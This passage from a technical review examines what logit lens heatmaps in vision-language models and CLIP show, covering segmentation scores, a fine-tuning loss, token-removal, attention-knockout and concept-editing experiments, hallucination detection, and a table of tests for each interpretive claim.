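The score is also hard to reconcile with other results. Feucht and colleagues got an mIoU below 25% with the plain logit lens on Qwen3-VL. The difference between Qwen versions can't fully explain the gap, because *Angular Supervision* reports an mIoU of 28.8% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ImageNet-S50, which contains photographs from 50 ImageNet categories and should be an easier test than RefCOCO.

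RefCOCO could be easier for a logit lens than Feucht and colleagues' test in one way, because it scores only the object that the phrase describes, while their test also counted minor objects in the picture. But it is harder in another way, because a logit lens can't single out one of several similar objects when the image comes before the question. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) describes this order as typical.

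Pooling may raise the score by giving large objects more weight, but it can also lower it. On RoboRefIt, a set of referring phrases for robots, the Xiaomi report lists the model Sa2VA-8B with an average per-image IoU of 58.7% but a pooled IoU of 27.9%. A few very large wrong masks can cause this gap because they add a lot to the pooled union. If the untrained heatmaps were diffuse, pooling would probably lower their score.

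It also matters whether the 63.2% came from SAM's masks or a threshold, and the follow-up lists the same figure as a result without SAM. The follow-up thresholds logit lens maps at the heatmap's mean, which did best of three candidates on RefCOCO's training set. Using the same rule on ImageNet-S50 may have lowered the score somewhat, but a measure that needs no threshold was also low, with only 34.2% of the heatmap's total value inside the object.

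The published score of 63.2% is weak evidence that the plain logit lens segments well on Qwen2.5-VL. The follow-up repeats the three untrained Qwen scores unchanged, so it isn't an independent check. An average IoU per phrase would show how much pooling contributes, and the score for a wrong word would show how much the masks depend on the query. Until someone reports these, the differences between rows of the table are more informative than the scores themselves.

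### Training the angle instead of the probability

The follow-up replaces the softmax probability with the cosine between an image token's last vector and the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The vector's length then has no effect, and a word's score doesn't depend on the scores of other words. Even without training, this raises Qwen2.5-VL's score from 63.2% to 66.2% on RefCOCO and from 28.8% to 36.9% on ImageNet-S50.

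The matching loss uses the angle $\alpha$ between the two vectors and a fixed margin $m$ of 0.5 radians:

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{\cos m - \cos(\alpha + m)}{1 + \cos m}$$

Training minimizes the average of $g$ over the object's tokens plus the average of $1-g$ over the rest. Masks rather than boxes determine which tokens belong to the object. Without the margin, the gradient would be proportional to $\sin\alpha$ and would shrink as a token lined up with the word. With the margin, it is proportional to $\sin(\alpha+m)$, which is still 0.48 when $\alpha=0$. The margin raised the RefCOCO score from 67.9% to 73.4%, and adding SAM2 raised it to 82.7%.

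Masks from another model can partly replace human labels. The model scored 69.6% when its training masks came from SAM3-I, a segmentation model that follows written instructions.

The improvement also carried over to objects that the training labels didn't cover. Of the 50 ImageNet-S50 categories, 24, including goldfish, grand piano and lemon, have no counterpart among COCO's 80. After training on RefCOCO, the mIoU rose from 33.5% to 51.6% for these 24 and from 39.8% to 62.4% for the other 26. The model must therefore have learned something more general than where to find COCO's categories, such as keeping each patch's content at its own token. In one example, maps for "kitten", "feline" and "tabby" also became sharper after training with the word "cat".

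*Youtu-VL* (2026) applies a related idea on a larger scale. Its developers add 150,000 visual codes to the vocabulary and train the model to predict them at image positions, as it predicts words at text positions. They also train image tokens on category labels, and allow several labels per patch because one patch can show several things. To segment a picture, the model first names the categories in it. A program then averages the logits of each name's tokens at every image token, enlarges the resulting grid and gives each pixel the category with the highest value. This is close to a logit lens heatmap, except that the developers trained the model to produce it.

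### What a trained heatmap is evidence of

After such training, the method is no longer zero-shot for localization, because the model has learned from boxes or masks where words belong. The heatmap also becomes weaker evidence about the original model. If the heatmap of a LLaVA model without this fine-tuning outlines a cat, the match must be a by-product of other training. After fine-tuning with the Logit Lens Loss, the same outline may reflect information the model already had or information the fine-tuning added.

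A linear classifier trained on image tokens raises a similar problem, but it leaves the model unchanged. This method instead trains the model to work with a fixed lens.

In principle, the last layer could learn to show the right word at each patch without changing the model's answers, because the loss acts on that layer's image vectors, which the answers don't draw on. In practice, the gradient also changes earlier layers, whose image vectors do reach the answers through attention. The size of that effect has to be measured.

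The follow-up's results suggest that the angular loss improves the heatmap more than the model's written answers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the heatmap's cIoU on RefCOCO from 66.8% to 73.4%. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote box coordinates as text, the share of good boxes rose only from 90.6% to 91.8%, although that share had less room to improve.

Tests that score only the model's written output are therefore the best evidence that the training affects more than the map. One of them uses 1,500 photographs from PixMo-Points, in which people marked the centres of objects. After fine-tuning on RefCOCO only, the models wrote the coordinates of each centre as text, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki measured the median error in pixels:

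| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |

These photographs have no known overlap with COCO. Qwen's error is also lower than the 7.13 pixels of Molmo-7B-D, a model trained on coordinates from PixMo.

For POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned the models on about 160,000 similar questions about COCO photographs. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 93.9% with the new loss. LLaVA's rose from 86.2% to 90.0% and 92.4%, respectively. Because the training questions resemble the test, the result for a Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned only on RefCOCO is better evidence of transfer. Its accuracy was 86.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 87.9% with the new loss. The latter is a small gain over the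 model before fine-tuning, about 34 more correct answers out of 3,000.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that the Logit Lens Loss preserved the model's general question-answering ability. With the angular loss, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, rose from 80.5% to 81.2%.

Xiaomi's results also suggest that training on regions can improve answers. Xiaomi backpropagates the mask loss into the image encoder's features, which the language model also uses. The model scored 87.4% on V\*Bench, compared with 82.2% for the Qwen3.5 model it started from. Other training data contributed to that gain, but in a separate comparison, adding masks to training with boxes improved scores on all three general perception tests.

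The Logit Lens Loss also changed where the model attends when it answers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained models on POPE questions, then compared the last answer token's average attention inside the object's box with its average over the whole image. Only the model trained with the new loss attended more to the box than to the image as a whole, even though the loss doesn't act on attention. This makes it more likely that the object's tokens contribute to the answer, but attention weights alone can't show how much the answer depends on them.

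## Testing whether the model uses what the heatmap shows

In one example from *Encoded but Unused*, a photograph shows a red traffic light, but the VLM identifies it as green. The heatmap for "red" might still fall exactly on the light. In that case, the model gave the wrong answer even though the image tokens contained the right information.

A good mask score supports the claim that the right word is readable at the right patches. People may also take a heatmap as evidence that the model's answer depends on those patches, or that the answer is correct, but the score supports neither claim. For example, a model might correctly answer "yes" to a question about a cat because it found a litter box. The heatmap for "cat" could still outline the animal correctly, even though the model didn't use those patches to answer.

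To test the second claim, one has to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

### Removing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 and from LLaVA-Phi, a version with a different language model. They used COCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects and chose a small object that appeared only once in each. They covered the object with noise and kept the photograph only if the model recognized the object in the original but not in the covered version. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the scene, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor.

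Neo and colleagues removed the chosen image tokens between the connector and the language model by replacing them with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Image tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, and an average token has roughly the norm of a typical image token, so the language model still gets a plausible input.

They measured the effect with three tests. They asked the model for a description and checked whether it still named the object, they asked whether the object was in the picture, and for 100 photographs they wrote an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's originally correct responses that became wrong. The average token counts apply to the first two tests.

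| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The gradient scores come from integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token raised the score for "yes". Replacing 40 tokens chosen by these scores did less damage than replacing the 33 tokens covering the object and one ring. Replacing random tokens had little effect, so inserting average tokens doesn't in itself cause the damage. Removing the register tokens also had little effect, which counts against the idea that the model identifies objects mainly from tokens that summarize the whole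 image.

The tokens around the object matter a lot. After losing only the object's own tokens, LLaVA still named the object in two thirds of the descriptions. Even when it also lost the first ring of tokens around the object, it answered about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Yet it had failed on these photographs when noise covered the object's pixels. The image encoder had probably moved information about the object to other patches before the tokens were removed. A heatmap that follows an object's outline perfectly can therefore leave out some of the tokens that the answer depends on.

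The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are less precise than they look. The filters left 4,318 photographs, but every value for object, gradient and register tokens in these two columns is a multiple of 1/39, so these values probably come from about 40 photographs. The yes-or-no results for LLaVA-Phi fit a total of 488 and show the same pattern more clearly. Replacing the object tokens and one ring around them made 86.5% of its answers wrong, compared with 26.6% for 40 gradient tokens and none for 40 random ones.

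The filter kept only photographs where the model needed the object's pixels, so the results show where the information is when the model uses it, but not how often the model relies on an object rather than its surroundings.

Neo and colleagues also found readable words that the model didn't need. In their picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to number words, but replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description. Someone who saw only a heatmap for "five" might have concluded that the model counted the apples at those patches.

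Replacing a token removes everything it contains, including colour, texture and context. The experiment therefore shows that answers can depend on the object's patches, but not that they depend on the part of the vector that the logit lens decodes as "cat".

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout leaves the image tokens unchanged but stops chosen positions from attending to them, the way the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Blocking attention at different layers also shows where in the model information passes from image to text.

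Neo and colleagues used their 100 open questions to test LLaVA-1.5 while blocking the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them. The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

| Tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
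| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position draws on the object mainly in the middle and late layers, and on the rest of the picture mainly in the early ones. But blocking its access to the object's tokens in all layers eliminated only a third of the correct answers, whereas replacing the same tokens had eliminated 86.7%. Most of the information must therefore be able to reach the answer by another route. Cutting off the bottom row of image tokens from the other image tokens had no effect, so the information doesn't seem to go through that row, where an earlier paper had suggested that VLMs collect a summary.

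The other route probably runs through the words of the prompt. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B, a VLM whose language model has 80 layers, to describe 80 COCO photographs. They blocked attention to the image tokens and had a second language model compare the objects in the new description with those in the original. The F1 score combines the share of the original objects that the new description kept with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. Because the second model doesn't match the lists perfectly, a description that blocking hardly affected scores only about 0.8.

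When the generated words couldn't attend to the image but the prompt could, F1 was 0.4. The prompt's words, "describe the image", had picked up enough information from the image for a rough description. For a photograph of a marine in a white cap, the model mentioned a person and sunglasses, but it missed the smartphone and called the cap black.

In the opposite experiment, only the generated words could attend to the image. F1 was 0, and the model sometimes apologized that it had no access to visual content. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's tokens hold a compressed version of the image that the model needs. The apologies also suggest a simpler possibility, that the prompt's tokens may signal whether there is an image to describe, and the model doesn't attempt a description without that signal.

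When the generated words could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, about as good as with no blocking. Access to the image after layer 40 made hardly any difference. In the middle layers, the words for small details also attended to the right places. For 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions when the generated words couldn't attend to the image, attention in layers 30 to 40 peaked within one token of the object 72.8% of the time.

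These results affect which layer to choose for a heatmap. In LLaVA-1.5, object names are easiest to read at around layer 26, but blocking attention to the object hurts performance most in layers 15 to 24. The model may use the information before it becomes easy to read as a word. No later step can use the image tokens' last-layer vectors. A heatmap that takes the maximum over layers may therefore get its brightest values from vectors that barely affect the answer.

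The model may also need only a few of the tokens that a heatmap marks on an object. Kaduri and colleagues kept the prompt's vectors and, in each layer, the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention while the model described the image. They then asked the model new yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark. Accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 84.8% with the full image and 61.0% with the prompt's vectors alone.

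### Erasing a word from the image tokens

Jiang and colleagues developed an edit called ProjectAway that comes closer to testing the decoded word itself. They run the object's name through the language model and take the vector $t$ of its last token at some layer. They then change every image token $k$ that points partly in this direction:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } k\cdot t > 0$$

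With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $k$ that lies along $t$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 3.5$ at layer 19. An image token with a component of 2 along "cat" then ends up with −5, so the edit makes the token point away from "cat" instead of only removing that component. The edited direction is related to the heatmap's but not the same, because $t$ is a hidden vector and the logit lens uses a row of the unembedding matrix.

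The table shows how often the caption stopped mentioning the object when the edit was applied to 5,000 COCO photographs.

| Model | Hallucinated objects, one at a time | Real objects, one at a time | All hallucinated objects together | All real objects together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 16.2% | 74.3% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 8.3% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to hallucinated objects being more weakly represented in the image tokens and so easier to remove. This fits with their lower probabilities, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the edit is proportional to the component it removes. A component of 10 along $t$ becomes −25 and a component of 1 becomes −2.5, so a strong component doesn't make an object harder to remove.

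Real objects must survive the edit for some other reason. The image tokens may also represent a real cat in other directions, such as those for fur, ears or "kitten", and later layers may rebuild "cat" from them. Or the text tokens may have already picked up information about the cat before the edit. This second explanation could apply to LLaVA, where 18 layers come before the edit. It is less likely for InstructBLIP, where the edit is at layer 1 and 84% of the real objects survived too. The first explanation therefore seems better for that model.

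The choice of settings also favours this result. Jiang and colleagues chose the layers and $\alpha$ to remove hallucinated objects, and rejected settings that reduced the number of real objects in the captions. With a larger $\alpha$, both kinds of object disappeared, but the captions became nonsense. Settings chosen to remove real objects might have removed more than the 7% to 16% that these settings removed.

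Hallucinated objects may also disappear for reasons that have little to do with the edited direction. If a model adds a chair to a description because rooms often have chairs, a small change anywhere in the caption might remove it. The totals suggest that captions do change a lot. Trying to remove all of LLaVA's hallucinated objects together eliminated 72.8% of them, but the total fell only from 4,372 to 3,348, so about 2,200 of the remaining ones must have been new. Erasing an unrelated word with the same strength would show how many hallucinations disappear merely because the caption changes, but the table of removal rates doesn't include this control.

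The experiment shows that editing image tokens can change what a model writes, even about objects that aren't in the picture. For real objects, it shows that the model usually doesn't need the edited direction, though the model may still use it when it's available.

### Swapping one object for another

In a swap, the model has to name something new, which is harder to explain by a fragile caption. Feucht and colleagues replaced objects inside Qwen3-VL using the matrix $L$ behind their verbalization lens. For a word with unembedding vector $u_c$, they calculate the direction $v_c = L^{+}u_c$ that the lens would turn into that word. The approximate inverse $L^{+}$ keeps only the strongest directions of $L$, because an exact inverse would greatly amplify its weakest ones. The edit then replaces one concept by another at every image token and layer:

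$$\lambda = \frac{a\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}, \qquad a' = a - \lambda v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}}$$

The amount added depends on how much of the old concept the token contained. A token of bare sky has $\lambda$ close to zero and hardly changes, so the edit mainly affects tokens where the lens detects the old object.

After a swap from "ant" to "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem and gave it the ant's reddish-brown colour. After a swap from "tractor" to "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently because the image tokens still contained the wheels, license plate and driver. The swaps changed the object's name but left much of its appearance, which is consistent with the explanation that real objects survive ProjectAway because their other properties remain.

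Feucht and colleagues tested the edit on 256 ImageNet photographs. A language model rated how prominent each concept was in the new description, how well the other details were preserved, and how coherent the text was. Directions from the verbalization lens worked better than the plain unembedding vectors, so the directions used to make a plain logit lens heatmap are not the most effective ones for changing the description.

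The swap generally required $\alpha$ above 1, so the new concept had to be stronger than the old one had been. At $\alpha = 10$, the swap damaged other details. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra strength is needed to override traces of the old object that $v_{\text{old}}$ doesn't capture. Because the swap needs this extra strength, the experiment is better evidence that these directions can control a description than that they normally do. Removing the ant without adding anything, and separately adding the iPod without removing the ant, would help show whether they normally do.

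The type of question may matter too. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the attention heads that make up $L$ in Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy on yes-or-no and number questions from VQAv2 didn't fall. Accuracy on questions with other answers, such as the type of food in a picture, fell slightly more than when they disabled random heads. The model may partly rely on these heads to name a cat but not need them to answer "Is there a cat?"

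### Information that is present but unused

The experiments so far changed the image tokens or the model's access to them. *Encoded but Unused* examines wrong answers and estimates how often the image tokens contained the information needed to answer correctly. It uses 6,074 photographs in which people had marked objects and labelled their properties. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", choosing from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

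The method uses the image tokens inside the object's marked region to test whether the right colour was present. For each token, it calculates the share of other colour words that the logit lens ranks below the right one. It averages these shares in each layer, and a small trained classifier turns the layer averages into a decision. A second classifier checks that the model represents the object at that location. When it used attention to detect the object, the combined test reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

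The method found both the object and the right property in 84.4% of the cases LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those Qwen answered wrongly. If these estimates are right, most of the errors came from failing to use information already in the image tokens.

A classifier can also find evidence that isn't there. Tokens on a fire engine might rank "red" highly because fire engines are usually red, even if the encoder has lost the colour. The paper therefore gives a lower bound for the share $\mu$ of errors in which the information was really present:

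$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found})}{P(\text{no evidence found after adding noise})}$$

The noise covers only the object and is weak enough that a person can still answer the question. For LLaVA, the classifiers found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that they found none in about 69% of cases after noise was added. The bound holds if the classifiers find nothing at least that often when information is truly missing. In that case, information is missing in at most 15.6 / 69, or about 22.5%, of the errors, and present in at least 77.5%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 61.0% for Qwen.

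The noise level is fairly cautious. At three times this strength, the classifiers found evidence in only about 10% of LLaVA's errors. But noise may be a poor substitute for models' actual errors, because it destroys the cues that could mislead a classifier. If the classifiers reported nothing in only half of the cases where information was missing, the bound would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors are failures to use available information is therefore safer for LLaVA than for Qwen.

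Evidence for the right colour can also coexist with evidence for a wrong one. For a white plate with a green rim, both "white" and "green" could rank above the other nine colours. If the model answers "green", it has used information about the plate, but not the information the question called for.

The researchers also tested whether more attention to the object would correct the answers. At every layer and head, they added 2 to the attention scores between the text and the object's tokens, which multiplies those weights by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales them. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with evidence and 12% of those without, but made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence supports the diagnosis, although about three quarters of those errors remained. The corrections among errors without evidence also suggest that the classifiers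 sometimes missed information that was there.

*Encoded but Unused* cites a related finding from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) by Stephanie Fu, Tyler Bonnen and colleagues. They showed that information easily recovered from the middle layers of an image encoder may still not influence a VLM's predictions.

Wu and colleagues' experiments in *From Drop-off to Recovery* don't show whether the model's written answer uses the information. Their linear classifiers test only whether the information is present, and their attention knockout, on an image where the model mistook a ceiling for sky, cut connections only between image tokens. Testing whether the answer uses the information requires blocking the path from the image tokens to the text, as Neo and colleagues and Kaduri and colleagues did.

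### What the heatmap values predict

The heatmap values can help to judge a model's answers even when the model doesn't use all the information in its image tokens. For example, Jiang and colleagues test whether an object is hallucinated by taking the highest probability of its word over all image tokens and layers. The table compares this test with one that uses the probability the model gave the word when writing it. The values are AUCs for separating real from hallucinated objects in captions of COCO photographs.

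| Model | Photographs | Probability of the written word | Highest probability in the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 500 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1 | 500 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The image tokens were the better guide for all four models. In the two older ones, the probability of the written word was nearly useless. A likely reason is that this probability also depends on the text so far. After "a table with several", the word "chairs" is probable even if the picture shows none. The image tokens come before the caption, so the caption can't affect them.

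The score can also be used to reduce hallucinations. Jiang and colleagues erased every mentioned object whose score fell below a cutoff, without using labels for the photograph. On 500 photographs, the number of hallucinated objects fell from 583 to 444 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 17.2%, while the captions mentioned the same share of the real objects as before.

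The score's success at detecting hallucinations also matters for the second claim. The score can detect a hallucination only when the caption names an object that the image tokens barely support, and there would be few such cases if captions always followed the image tokens. So the better the score detects hallucinations, the less safe it is to assume that the caption describes what the heatmap shows.

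The maximum probability is also mainly evidence about whether an object is somewhere in the picture. A score based on it was barely better than chance at separating an object's region from the rest of a crowded photograph. A high value for "green" doesn't confirm that the hair is green when there is a green jacket nearby.

### What CLIP's heatmap leaves out

For CLIP, the heatmap partly shows what the model uses, because each patch value in Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition is a share of CLIP's actual output. But the decomposition covers only direct contributions. Most of these arise in the last four layers, and by then a patch vector has already taken in information from the rest of the picture. The vector at a bird's wing, for example, may contain information about the lake behind it. If the class token draws on that vector, the heatmap assigns the lake's contribution to the wing.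 Gandelsman and colleagues note that they didn't study such indirect effects.

The Waterbirds dataset shows why the difference matters. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Models often rely on the background, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

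Gandelsman and colleagues used their TextSpan descriptions to find heads that respond to locations, and replaced these heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same five times with ten random heads and reported the best result.

| Heads replaced | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
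| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

On ViT-L-14, worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points. Random heads accounted for up to 10 of these, so the gain specific to the location heads is nearer 15 points, and it is only 5 or 6 for the other two encoders. Still, the background clearly influenced the label. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't score heatmaps on Waterbirds, but the same decomposition segments ImageNet's objects well, so it can very likely find these birds too. CLIP evidently classified the birds by their surroundings despite being able to locate them.

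Subtracting the "landbird" heatmap from the "waterbird" heatmap would show which patches raise the "waterbird" score above the "landbird" score. A heatmap for "bird" would only show which patches make the image similar to "bird". Suppose the bird's patches add 0.30 to the "waterbird" score and 0.29 to the "landbird" score, while the background adds 0.15 to "waterbird" and 0.05 to "landbird". The bird is brighter in both heatmaps, but CLIP scores "waterbird" 0.11 higher, and 0.10 of that comes from the background.

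The subtraction still can't reveal background information that has already moved into the bird's patches. Finding it requires changing the background and running the encoder again.

### A test for each claim

The table lists what each claim requires. Two rows cover whether the model uses what the heatmap shows, because an answer can depend on a patch without depending on the word decoded from it.

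| Claim | Experiment | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The word is readable at the right patches | Score the heatmap against human-drawn masks | Heatmaps for wrong and absent words |
| The answer depends on those patches | Replace the tokens that the heatmap marks with average tokens, with and without a ring of neighbours | The same number of random tokens, and the tokens of another object |
| The answer depends on the decoded word | Erase or swap the word's direction in the image tokens | An unrelated word at the same strength |
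| The answer is correct | Compare the answer with human labels | Photographs in which the surroundings suggest a different answer |

In the second row, the tokens to replace should be chosen from the heatmap. Neo and colleagues chose theirs from COCO's labels, so their result shows that the object's region matters but doesn't test any particular heatmap. If the answer is still correct after the replacement, the next step is to hide the object's pixels before the encoder processes them. If the answer becomes wrong only then, the model probably relied on information that the encoder had moved to other patches. If it is still correct, the model was probably guessing from the scene.

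For a VLM, attention knockout can show in which layers the answer depends on the image tokens the heatmap marks. A heatmap from those layers is more relevant than one from the layer with the best masks. It helps to block attention to the marked tokens from the prompt's words as well as from the answer's position, since the information can reach the answer through either.

Photographs with misleading surroundings are worth collecting first because they are useful in every row. Given a picture of a duck in a meadow, a model that relies on the duck should give a different answer from one that relies on the meadow.
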